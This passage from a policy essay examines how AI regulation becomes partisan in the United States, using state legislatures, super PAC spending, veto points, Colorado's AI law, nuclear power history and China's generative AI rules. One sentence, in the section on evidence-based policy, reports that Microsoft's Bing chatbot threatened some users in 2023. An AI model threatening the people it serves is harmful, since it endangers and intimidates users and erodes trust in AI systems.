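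Party cues can also encourage compliance. In a 2021 experiment, Sophia Pink and colleagues found that unvaccinated Republicans were more willing to get a COVID-19 vaccine after seeing Republican politicians endorse it than after seeing Democrats give the same advice.

Distrust may have outlasted the emergency. In *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA*, Elder and O'Brian (2026) followed a group of Americans mostly born between 1977 and 1982. Between 2020 and 2022, about 0.2% of those who called themselves very liberal died of internal causes such as heart disease and cancer. The death rate was 1.1 percentage points higher among the very conservative (95% interval 0.2 to 2.1). Excluding COVID-19 deaths reduced the difference to 0.8 points, which could be due to chance.

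In a separate survey of 21,751 people, Elder and O'Brian found that Republicans trusted their own doctors less than Democrats did and were less inclined to follow their advice. These differences, about 3 points on a 100-point scale, seem too small to explain much of the gap in deaths, and the study can't show that politics caused either.

The vaccine evidence does not apply directly to AI. Every adult had to decide whether to get vaccinated, while a rule about testing AI models would bind a small number of companies, and their customers' party loyalties would hardly affect whether the companies obeyed it. Partisan sorting would do more damage to advice that works only if the public follows it, such as a warning not to rely on a chatbot for drug doses.

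### How the states began to divide over AI

AI was not clearly a partisan issue when state legislatures first took it up. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey of 129 state legislators conducted in late 2021 and early 2022. About two thirds thought it was better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Most in both parties, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans, said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than fairly easy to address.

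Democrats and Republicans agreed less when the questions became specific. Among Democrats, 67% favored formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, most of whom preferred looser oversight. About half of Democrats thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans. Driverless cars were not part of an older dispute between the parties, and 28% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans thought their risks outweighed the benefits.

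Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can trigger a party split: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy area they attach the issue to. They traced these triggers through four sets of debates over laws that passed.

In Idaho in 2019, a Republican proposed a bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, which opponents denied. The supporters then dropped the requirement to show that the software was free of bias and asked only that the public be able to inspect it. The legislature unanimously passed that version. An association of bail insurers had helped draft the bill because its members would lose business if judges released more people without bail. Republicans who might have resisted a civil rights group could therefore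 support regulation at the request of an established industry.

Colorado's 2021 vote on a bill about AI in insurance pricing followed party lines. The debate was about racial discrimination from the start. Ten insurance associations testified against the bill or asked for major changes, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for it, and no academics testified. A year later, some of the same Republicans voted for stricter controls on facial recognition. Six academics supported that bill, and only two witnesses opposed it. The bill covered schools as well as the police, so it did not look like another argument about crime.

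Jacobson and colleagues call this choice of surroundings "subsystem shopping". It can keep an issue out of a party fight, but it can also leave the original problem unaddressed. Idaho's bill became bipartisan by dropping the dispute over bias, so a unanimous vote did not mean that the legislature had dealt with the problem its supporters first raised. In Illinois, both parties agreed in 2019 that employers must tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. They agreed partly because the law required little, and some Republicans broke away two years later when an amendment required certain employers to report applicants' race.

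The evidence is limited. Only about 2% of the invited legislators took the survey, and the case studies leave out failed bills, where party conflict may have done the most harm.

### Congress and the voters

The division in Congress has since become much clearer. In 2024 a House task force of twelve Democrats and twelve Republicans agreed on 85 recommendations about AI. In 2026 a journalist at NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, collected public statements and bills from 256 members of Congress and classified each member's view of AI as positive, critical or mixed. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. Fewer than 15% of either party took the other party's usual position.

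The classification was subjective, as its author acknowledged, and it covered only about half of Congress. A member who favours both faster construction of power lines and stricter safety tests does not fit well on one scale. The author emailed every member to check the ratings, then moved a dozen Democrats from critical to mixed, many after anxious messages from their staff. Those twelve were 9% of the Democrats in the survey, so without the changes the critical share would have been close to 70% too. Only one Republican office asked for a change, from mixed to very positive. Republicans in Congress seem comfortable with their side of the argument, while many Democrats don't want to be seen as opponents of AI.

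Voters have not divided in the same way. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published in October 2026, reports that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. The following month, Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* compared five surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in each. GMF's *Making AI—and Making It Work for All* reports that majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents oppose building data centres near them, as the local ballots in November also suggested.

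On the general question, voters resemble the first row of the earlier table, while Congress has moved some way towards the last. This fits a pattern in which leaders divide first and voters follow, so the agreement among voters may not last. Jacobson and colleagues cite recent polling that already shows growing party differences over how to govern AI. A shared feeling that AI is moving too fast may also be as fragile as the state legislators' shared concern about ethics, because someone who wants a new federal agency and someone who wants to leave AI to the states could both say it is moving too fast.

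Disputes inside both parties also give reason to doubt that the parties will separate completely. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* describes several from August 2026. New York's Democratic governor had paused data centre construction for a year, and a progressive state senator wanted a longer pause. A conservative group led by a Tea Party veteran was protesting against data centres, although people close to the Trump administration said the group had no influence there. Progressives in Congress were seeking libertarian Republicans' help to limit surveillance. GMF adds that a group led by Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, wants the government to test and approve dangerous AI systems before release, while the Democratic governors of Michigan and Pennsylvania are trying to attract AI investment.

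### Money on both sides

Donors usually speed up partisan sorting by backing one party, but the two main networks of AI donors each back both. They work through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

The super PAC network Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, another network, wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to a related non-profit. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that each network has one arm for Democrats and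 another for Republicans.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, most of it before November (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). More than a quarter went to one Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

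Of the competitive races in November, it spent the most on the Senate race in South Carolina, where the Republican it supported, Darline Graham, lost. Her opponent had called her "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that it spent $4.8 million on her, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts the figure at nearly $4.1 million. Public First spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman in Colorado who lost his seat, but a Republican it had supported in an Alabama primary lost in November.

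Win rates are a poor measure of what such money achieves. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) illustrates this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main network, which won 91% of its races overall. Its candidate was the favourite in 74 of those races, and it won them all. In the 18 competitive races, where money might have mattered, it won 10, or 56%. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats.

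The losses are also hard to interpret. Most Republicans whom either AI network backed in close races lost, but *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress that night. Many of those Republicans would probably have lost even without help from AI companies.

The money may have more effect on politicians who never become targets. White told Michigan Public that a major aim was to send a message to other candidates thinking of taking a position on AI regulation. If that works, leaders who fear an expensive campaign against them will avoid taking visible positions, which interrupts sorting at the first step. But voters would also know less about what they are voting for.

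### If persuasion becomes cheap

Campaign advertising is an expensive way to change minds, and AI may provide cheaper ways. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models how leaders would use them. In the model, a leader needs majority support for whichever of two policies she prefers, and her preference may change with circumstances. She can pay to shift public opinion, but large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones.

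Suppose 70% of the public supports the policy she wants today, but there is a 50% chance that she will want the opposite next year. Suppose also that the effort needed to move opinion equals the square of the number of percentage points moved. If she waits, she may have to lower support by 20 points, to 50%, which would take 400 units of effort, so her expected effort is 200. If she lowers support to about 63% now, that takes 44 units today, with a 50% chance of another 178 next year, for an expected total of 133. She therefore weakens support for a policy she currently favours, because a more evenly divided public is easier to turn around.

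Preparing for a change of mind is worthwhile more often when persuasion costs less. Suppose getting her way next year is worth only 200 to her. Preparing then brings an expected gain of 100 but costs 133, so she doesn't do it. If the cost of persuasion halves, preparing costs 67 and she goes ahead.

A leader who faces a rival may prefer a majority too large for him to overturn, because he can turn around a divided public as cheaply as she can. If he would pay up to 400, he can move opinion by 20 points, so she needs 70% support to be safe. If persuasion costs a quarter as much, he can move opinion by 40 points and she needs 90%. Up to a point, cheaper persuasion can therefore push rivals towards building consensus. In Kunievsky's long-run simulations, though, very cheap persuasion made such majorities impossible to defend, and opinion moved towards an even split.

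Kunievsky uses "polarisation" to mean how close opinion is to an even split, which is different from both the distance between parties and party sorting. All three rows of the earlier table have 60% support, so they are equally polarised by his measure. The voters in his model don't belong to parties. Where two parties are about equally strong, though, a leader who wanted an even split might get one by turning the issue into a party matter. This is a guess that extends the model, not one of its results, and Kunievsky offers no data on whether real leaders behave this way.

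### The case for a party fight

Some political scientists have wanted more party conflict. In 1950 a committee of the American Political Science Association complained that the two parties were too loosely organised to offer voters a real choice or to carry out their promises. When each party contains every opinion on a technology, a voter who wants stricter rules can't tell which party to support, or which to blame if nothing happens. Popper similarly defended two-party systems because they let voters hold a party accountable.

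Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, apply this argument to AI. They cite a 2025 survey in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators involved in AI policy. They think President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws clarified where the political factions stood, and they want candidates to take up the issue so that voters can hold them to account. On this view, the quiet bipartisanship of earlier years let politicians express concern without having to do much, which fits what happened in Illinois.

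The argument is strongest when a party can win an election, pass its rule and answer to voters for the results. In the sorted example, the party with 50 supporters could enact the rule as soon as it controlled the government. But its opponents could repeal the rule after the next election, and companies would have little reason to invest in complying with a rule that might last only two years. Accountability also requires voters to care enough about AI for it to affect their vote.

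Parties can also take clear positions without opposing each other. Both could promise to test AI systems and argue about which had done it better. Voters could then punish incompetence without putting the testing rule at risk in every election. This kind of competition is possible when majorities in both parties want roughly the same thing, as they may still do on AI.

A voter who wants stricter rules can now tell fairly well which party in Congress is more likely to favour them, though this would have been difficult in 2022. But most legislation needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so the party she elects can still blame the other when nothing passes.

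## When dispute delays or blocks a decision

The Senate's 60-vote rule is a veto point, a stage at which somebody can stop or delay a decision. A federal law on testing AI systems would also have to get through committees in both chambers, a House vote, the president and probably the courts. If a proposal had to pass ten such stages and had an independent 90% chance at each, its chance of passing all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

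Real stages are seldom independent. If the same people would raise the same objection every time, a proposal that survives the first stage will probably survive the rest, so its overall chance is closer to 90%. The ten stages also stop bad proposals more often than good ones. If the stages are independent, a bad proposal with a 70% chance at each stage gets through about 3% of the time. A legislature that received equal numbers of good and bad proposals would pass about twelve good ones for every bad one, but it would block nearly two thirds of the good ones.

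### Who can say no

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines a "veto player" as anyone whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. A president or a second chamber is an institutional veto player, and a party that a coalition government can't do without is a partisan one. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, argues that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows or as their views move apart.

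Suppose a state's rule on hospital software has a strictness of 4 out of 10. The governor wants 5, the state senate wants 8, and each will accept any change that brings the rule closer to what it wants. They can agree on anything between 4 and 6. Adding a lower house that wants 6 makes no difference, because it would accept all of those rules too, but adding one that wants 3 blocks every change. Party sorting can also block change by moving the existing players apart.

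According to *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs*, political scientists usually assume that a country with many veto players is better at keeping its commitments and worse at adapting. Tsebelis doesn't try to say which institutions are better. A company that must spend millions to comply with a rule benefits when a country keeps its commitments, but people whom an outdated rule fails to protect suffer when it is slow to adapt.

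In the United States, many of the people who can block a decision do so through the courts. Robert Kagan calls this adversarial legalism, which Nelson, in *Which way to true justice?*, defines as making policy, carrying it out and resolving disputes through lawyer-dominated litigation. In *Adversarial Legalism*, Kagan (2001) found that Americans rely on lawsuits and legal threats more than people in other rich countries do. American laws are also more complicated, court cases more expensive and penalties harsher.

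Kagan recognises the benefits of all this litigation. The Regulatory Review's *Kagan the Explorer* (2013) mentions the secrets that lawsuits exposed in the asbestos and tobacco industries. It also explains why litigation appeals to American politicians. A Congress that can't agree to pay for a large agency can let citizens sue instead, which looks like a cheaper way to govern. But lawsuits are expensive and unpredictable, and even someone who expects to lose can use one to cause delay. If a developer is paying interest on a loan, a two-year case may be enough to kill the project.

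### What a late correction does

Slow decisions can also make later corrections worse. Suppose an agency is 100 inspectors short, and each year it hires enough to fill 80% of the shortage shown in its latest figures. If the figures are current, it is 20 short after one year and 4 short after two. If they are a year old, they still show a shortage of 100 in the second year, so the agency hires another 80 and ends up with 60 too many.

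The general rule is

next gap = present gap − k × (gap d periods ago)

where k is the share of the recorded gap that the agency tries to close and d is the age of its figures. With k = 0.8 and a gap that had been 100 for some time, the results are as follows. A negative number means too many inspectors.

| Period | Current figures (d = 0) | One period old (d = 1) | Two periods old (d = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
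| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | −60 | −60 |
| 3 | 1 | −76 | −140 |
| 4 | 0 | −28 | −156 |
| 5 | 0 | 33 | −108 |
| 6 | 0 | 55 | 4 |
| 7 | 0 | 29 | 129 |
| 8 | 0 | −15 | 215 |

When its figures are one period old, the agency overshoots in both directions by shrinking amounts, but when they are two periods old, the swings grow. If k is the share of the recorded gap that the agency corrects each period and d is the age of its figures in periods, the gap settles at zero only if k is positive and below 2 sin(π / (2(2d + 1))). That limit is 2 when d is 0, 1 when d is 1, and about 0.62 when d is 2. An agency with very old figures would do better to correct half the recorded gap at a time.

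A period here is the time between one correction and the next. If a technology changes slowly enough for yearly corrections, a one-year delay is one period. If it needs a correction every six months, the same delay is two periods. An agency that still tries to close 80% of the gap each time will then cause swings that grow instead of shrink, even though it acts no more slowly than before.

This illustration is not evidence of how any real agency behaves. A competent manager would remember how many people she hired last year and subtract them. Legislatures also seem more likely to leave an old rule alone than to overcorrect it repeatedly.

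### Nuclear power in four democracies

Nuclear power shows what opponents do with the veto points a country gives them. Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, compared anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. He classified the countries by how open their politics was to new demands and how capable the state was of carrying out its policies. He also calculated how late their reactors were. These are the average delays, in months, for plants that utilities had originally planned to finish between 1976 and 1980:

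| Country | Open to new demands? | State's capacity to carry out policy | Delay by the start of the 1980s | Delay by 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | Strong | 17.2 | 26 |
| France | No | Strong | 15.9 | 16 |
| United States | Yes | Weak | 73.7 | 86 |
| West Germany | No | Weak | 42.2 | 56 |

Openness alone did not produce long delays. Sweden let opponents argue their case through the political parties and held a national referendum in 1980, yet its reactors were at first hardly later than those of France, where protesters had few ways to influence the government. The long delays came in the two countries with weak states. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* explains that opponents in West Germany used the courts, the division of power between federal and state governments, and a nuclear waste disposal law.

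With only one country of each kind, many other differences could explain the pattern. France, for example, had a single state-owned utility that repeatedly ordered the same reactor design. One rival explanation is that governments protect nuclear power when their country has no strong oil companies. Kitschelt replies that West Germany and Sweden also had fairly weak energy industries, yet retreated from nuclear power.

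*The Conflict over Nuclear Energy* concludes that neither a critical public nor large protests were enough to change nuclear policy. Lawsuits gained opponents time, but Kitschelt found no case in the United States or West Germany in which an appeals court had permanently revoked a reactor's licence.

### How much of the cost was the opponents' doing?

Delays were expensive. A utility that owed $1 billion on a nearly finished reactor, at 10% interest, would owe about $1.8 billion after the average American delay of 74 months and about $1.14 billion after the French delay of 16 months.

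Opponents of the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island clearly decided the outcome. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, federal rules required an emergency plan for the area around a reactor. In 1983 Suffolk County concluded that a safe evacuation of Long Island was impossible and refused to take part in an emergency plan. The utility finished the plant at a cost of roughly $6 billion but never sold its power commercially.

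Most American reactors became expensive for more ordinary reasons too. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020) that "soft" costs, such as engineering and supervising workers, made up more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987. Demand for electricity grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis than utilities had expected, and they cancelled more than 100 reactors. Some of those plants would have wasted money even if nobody had objected to them.

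France is the best test of whether opponents were mainly to blame for delays and rising costs, because they had so little influence there. Arnulf Grubler's *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010) found that construction costs still rose steeply over the life of the programme, though later research using audited figures found a much smaller rise. The French utility EDF began building a reactor at Flamanville in 2007 and planned to finish it in 2012. The reactor first supplied power to the grid in December 2024, at about four times the original budget. Faulty welds and weak steel contributed much more to the delay and overspending than protesters did.

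The opponents' share of the added cost is hard to estimate, because much of their influence passed through the regulator. When a critic pointed out a flaw and the regulator ordered a new pipe in a half-built plant, the critic, the regulator and the engineer who had missed the flaw all contributed to the increase.

Some of those changes made reactors safer. In 1972 and 1973 the Union of Concerned Scientists challenged the US Atomic Energy Commission over the systems that cool a reactor's core in an emergency. The hearings ran to more than a hundred days and revealed doubts among the commission's own experts. The commission then tightened its rules, which included lowering the maximum permitted temperature of the metal around the fuel from 2,300°F to 2,200°F. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave regulation to a separate body.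 The larger improvements in training and operation came later, and were prompted more by the accident at Three Mile Island than by debate.

### What Germany's exit cost

Germany shut down about half of its nuclear capacity within months of the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan and closed its last reactors in 2023. Forty years of protest had made nuclear power unpopular enough for the country to act quickly. The German case is therefore more useful for judging whether opponents got a sound rule than whether they delayed one.

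Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated the social cost of the shutdown at €3 billion to €8 billion a year in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022). They trained a machine-learning model on hourly power plant records from 2010 to 2019 to predict what each plant would have produced if the closed reactors had kept running. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Most of the cost came from deaths due to air pollution, and the researchers conclude that the benefits of the shutdown could exceed its cost only for someone who greatly overestimated the danger of a nuclear accident.

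The estimated cost depends on the method. An earlier version of the study, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), put it at about $12 billion a year. The estimate also depends on assumptions about how the German electricity system would have developed if it had kept all its reactors, which is harder to predict with every year after 2011. But even the lowest estimate is large, and because burning more coal kills people, the direction of the result is hard to dispute.

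Even so, 81% of Germans supported the policy in a 2015 survey cited by Deschenes (2022) in *Out of phase*. He suggests that people can easily picture a nuclear accident, and many Germans remembered Chernobyl, whereas nobody can say which power station caused a particular death from lung disease. If he is right, decades of public argument informed people very well about the danger of nuclear accidents but badly about lung disease caused by power stations.

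### The case against vetoes

Several recent books argue that the United States has too many veto points. In *Political Order and Political Decay* (2014), Francis Fukuyama calls the result "vetocracy". He thinks the constitution's checks and balances worked tolerably while the parties overlapped, but produced gridlock once the parties moved apart and well-funded interest groups learned to use every veto point. In Tsebelis's terms, the number of veto players hardly changed, but the ideological distance between them grew.

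In the 1960s and 1970s, reformers created environmental reviews and rights to sue so that citizens could stop harmful projects. In *Abundance* (2025), a book aimed at their fellow liberals, Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson argue that people now use these tools to stop housing, railways and clean energy. California's voters, for instance, approved money for a high-speed railway in 2008, and it still carries no passengers. In *Why Nothing Works* (2025), Marc Dunkelman blames a split in the progressive tradition between a side that wants a government strong enough to do big things and a side that wants to protect people from powerful officials. He thinks the second side has been winning since the 1970s.

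The best evidence for this view comes from roads. Leah Brooks and Zachary Liscow found in *Infrastructure Costs* (2023) that the real cost of building a mile of American interstate highway more than tripled between the 1960s and the 1980s. Higher wages and material prices did not explain the increase. Its timing fits the growth of what they call "citizen voice", the new laws and lawsuits that gave residents a say. The later highways also had more features that residents wanted, such as noise barriers. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because incomes also rose and richer people may simply have wanted better roads.

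Defenders of vetoes can point to the same highways. When building was cheap, engineers ran interstates through poor and often Black neighbourhoods whose residents had no way to stop them. Building was cheaper partly because those residents bore some of the burden. A kidney patient like Clive Grawe, whose rank would have dropped under the first proposed formula, was in a similar position.

This is a good argument for giving a veto to people with little power, but they aren't usually the ones who use it. Katherine Levine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer found in *Neighborhood Defenders* (2019) that the people who spoke at planning meetings in Massachusetts were older than their neighbours, more likely to own their homes, and mostly opposed to new housing. Lawsuits probably favour the well-off even more, because they cost more than attending a meeting.

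### When waiting is worth it

The other defence of delay is that it gives the government time to learn more, which is valuable if a mistake would be permanent. Suppose a new technology has an 80% chance of being safe and bringing a benefit of 100, and a 20% chance of doing permanent harm of 300. Approving it now has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. Suppose also that waiting a year reduces the benefit by a tenth but reveals for certain whether the technology is safe. The government then approves it only if it is safe, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 90 = 72.

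Now suppose the government could undo the harm, at a total loss of 30. Approving the technology at once is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 30 = 74, slightly more than waiting. This is the reasoning behind Collingridge's preference for decisions that people can reverse with little loss.

The argument for waiting depends on learning something during the year. If the government knows no more by then, waiting has only reduced the benefit, and approval is worth 12 instead of 20. Doing nothing can also be irreversible. AIDS patients who died before a drug reached them could not benefit from a better trial, and people who died from coal smoke while a reactor stood idle could not benefit if it started up later.

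It is therefore useful to ask whether people learn anything at a given veto point. The hearings on reactor cooling were slow but produced a better rule, while a lawsuit filed only to run up a developer's interest payments is slow and adds no knowledge.

### Washington and AI, 2025 to 2026

American AI law has had many veto points, and people on each side have used them. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a provision to pre-empt state AI laws, barring states from enforcing most of them for ten years. State officials of both parties objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because the provision's main champion, Ted Cruz, had tried to save a shorter version and voted for removal only after the compromise collapsed.

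President Trump tried another approach in December 2025, issuing Executive Order 14365. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes the order as a process for discouraging, challenging and possibly pre-empting state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed a court or Congress to act.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Every such bargain is difficult because companies want to escape 50 sets of rules and safety advocates don't want to give up the state laws until they have a strong federal one, so each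 side can withhold what the other needs.

By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). Some House Democrats wanted to postpone the recess until safeguards had passed (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026). But according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only thing Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms was a fairly toothless measure on electricity costs.

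The White House bypassed Congress by seeking voluntary commitments from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, the companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Because the accord changed no law, it needed no vote and was quick to agree, but it also gives regulators no new power over a company that stops cooperating.

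### The Colorado law that never took effect

Colorado's legislature did pass an AI act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024. The act, which the Stanford lab later used for its Deliberative Poll, required companies to guard against discrimination in important decisions. Polis had doubts from the start. According to Simon's *Colorado’s AI Act*, he, the attorney general and the law's own sponsors published a letter in June calling for changes.

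An attempt to amend the law failed in the spring of 2025, so Polis put the law on the agenda of a special session that August, which he had called mainly to close a $750 million budget shortfall. More than 100 companies and organisations hired about 150 lobbyists. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported shouting in the hallways. Consumer advocates and part of the tech industry reached a tentative deal on a Sunday, but it collapsed the next day, mainly over how liable the developers and users of an AI system should be if it discriminated. Robert Rodriguez, the sponsor, gave up his thirteen-page rewrite and settled for moving the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

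The law lasted less than nine months after Simon took its survival as proof of its resilience. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the federal Justice Department joined the suit. Colorado's attorney general then joined both in asking the court to suspend its deadlines, because legislators might soon rewrite the law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge halted enforcement on 27 April.

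Four days later Rodriguez introduced a replacement bill. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that the bill passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, and Polis signed it on 14 May. After two years of stalemate, the formal process took thirteen days because negotiators had already worked out most of the deal. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Colorado Technology Association both spoke in favor of the bill at its first hearing. The state chamber of commerce, a communications workers' union and Consumer Reports wanted amendments, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026).

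The new law requires less. Companies must tell people when they use an automated system for an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the system's role within 30 days and let the person correct wrong data and ask for a human review. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix any fixable violation before suing. At the signing, Rodriguez told CBS News that his original law had been "pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been ahead of his time.

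These duties begin on 1 January 2027, eleven months after the original law's start date and more than 31 months after Polis signed it. In October the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months more. Writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs and that the state's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" would not bind it later. Businesses need to know what a rule requires before they can follow it, but the state was still drafting the details in October partly because it had replaced the whole law in May.

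### Who caused the delay?

The public seems to have had little to do with it. Lobbyists and legislators argued over liability in August 2025, and a company and the federal government took the dispute to court in April 2026. A lawsuit is a form of contention, but this one is very different from opposition by worried residents. Public opposition did help to stop the Senate from pre-empting state regulation in 2025.

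Lobbying probably explains more of the delay than anything else, but not all of it. The governor disliked the law before the special session brought 150 lobbyists to Denver, and Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect* reports an official estimate that the law would cost the state itself $2.5 million to $5 million a year. The August deal also fell apart over a hard question, which was who should pay if a bank uses a developer's system in a way the developer never intended and unfairly turns down Black applicants. People who honestly didn't know the answer would have asked for more time, as would lobbyists paid to prevent one.

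Federalism let Colorado act while Congress was stuck, but it then gave xAI and the Justice Department a state law to challenge in federal court. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms, though she thinks they could lead to a national standard.

### Asking for more evidence

Uncertainty is a respectable reason to delay a decision, which makes it easy to abuse. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Each time, companies funded doubtful research and then insisted it was too early to act. The paper places a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing a California AI bill, with the subjects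 blanked out so that readers can try to guess which is which.

Similar wording doesn't show a similar motive, and Casper and colleagues warn against assuming that everyone who asks for evidence is acting for industry. Their better argument is that companies hold much of the evidence about AI systems and have reasons to keep it private. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and there is no data on a disaster that hasn't happened yet. A government that waits for evidence before it acts may therefore be waiting for evidence that nobody is producing.

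They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, for example, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Not knowing enough about an ingredient can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to require the label sooner, because the label produces information. They list fifteen process measures for AI, including registration of the largest models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

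Opponents reply that paperwork is a burden and may lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that large developers have already promised to do much of this, and that evidence-based policy is working as it should if the information persuades legislators to go further. The second answer is convincing, but the first is less so, at least when they call the cost of sometimes making the wrong company register "practically negligible". Registering a model is cheap, but American reactors became expensive largely because of engineering and supervision, and each extra requirement may have looked small at the time.

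Critics of nuclear power also asked for more proof, about cooling systems and waste, and some would never have accepted any. We can more easily tell whether people want an answer or just a delay by seeing whether they will support a way to get the answer. Colorado's original law would have required companies to assess their systems for discrimination. Polis's proposed replacement, which his office said had broad support from industry and consumer advocates, removed the requirement for bias audits.

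## What governments that suppress dissent gain and lose

Colorado needed two years to replace an AI law that never took effect. China's rules on generative AI, which produces text or images, took effect 126 days after the government published a draft. This contrast raises the question of whether a country would govern technology better if its officials could ignore lobbyists, lawsuits and protests.

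It is fairer to compare governments that allow public argument with real governments that suppress it than with an imaginary government that already knows the answer and wants what is best for everybody. Any dispute looks wasteful beside that ideal. Officials who suppress dissent make mistakes and have friends in industry, as officials do anywhere, and they can punish people for pointing this out.

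### Acting quickly and planning ahead

A government with few veto players can decide quickly, keep to a plan for longer than one term of office, and override people who object. China began building a high-speed railway between Beijing and Shanghai in 2008, the same year Californians voted for a high-speed railway of their own, and opened it in 2011. It has subsidised electric cars since 2009, and by 2024 nearly half the new cars sold there were electric or plug-in hybrids. The United States had a subsidy too, but Congress ended it in 2025.

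A country can get these advantages without silencing anyone. Norway has favoured electric cars since the 1990s, under governments of left and right, and almost nine in ten new cars sold there in 2024 were fully electric. French opponents of nuclear power had few ways to stop a reactor, but they could still publish and vote.

China's AI rules are a good test of regulatory speed. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued its draft on 11 April 2023, took comments until May, and published the final measures with six other agencies in July. They took effect on 15 August, two weeks before the Chinese company Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie, to the general public. The rules came very early relative to how widely the technology was in use.

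The comparison with Colorado is a little too favorable to China. The measures are a regulation rather than a law, and The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) calls the three months between the draft and the final text unusually quick. A broader AI law was on the Chinese cabinet's agenda for 2023, according to Morrison Foerster's *China* (2023), but China had not passed one two years later.

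The agencies also listened to objections. After public feedback, they substantially revised the draft and became more tolerant of immature services, according to Duan, Cai and Jin (2023). Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead* explains that the agencies exempted organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. They also dropped a limit on profiling users and a duty to check users' real identities, according to Cooley's *China issues measures on generative artificial intelligence services* (2023).

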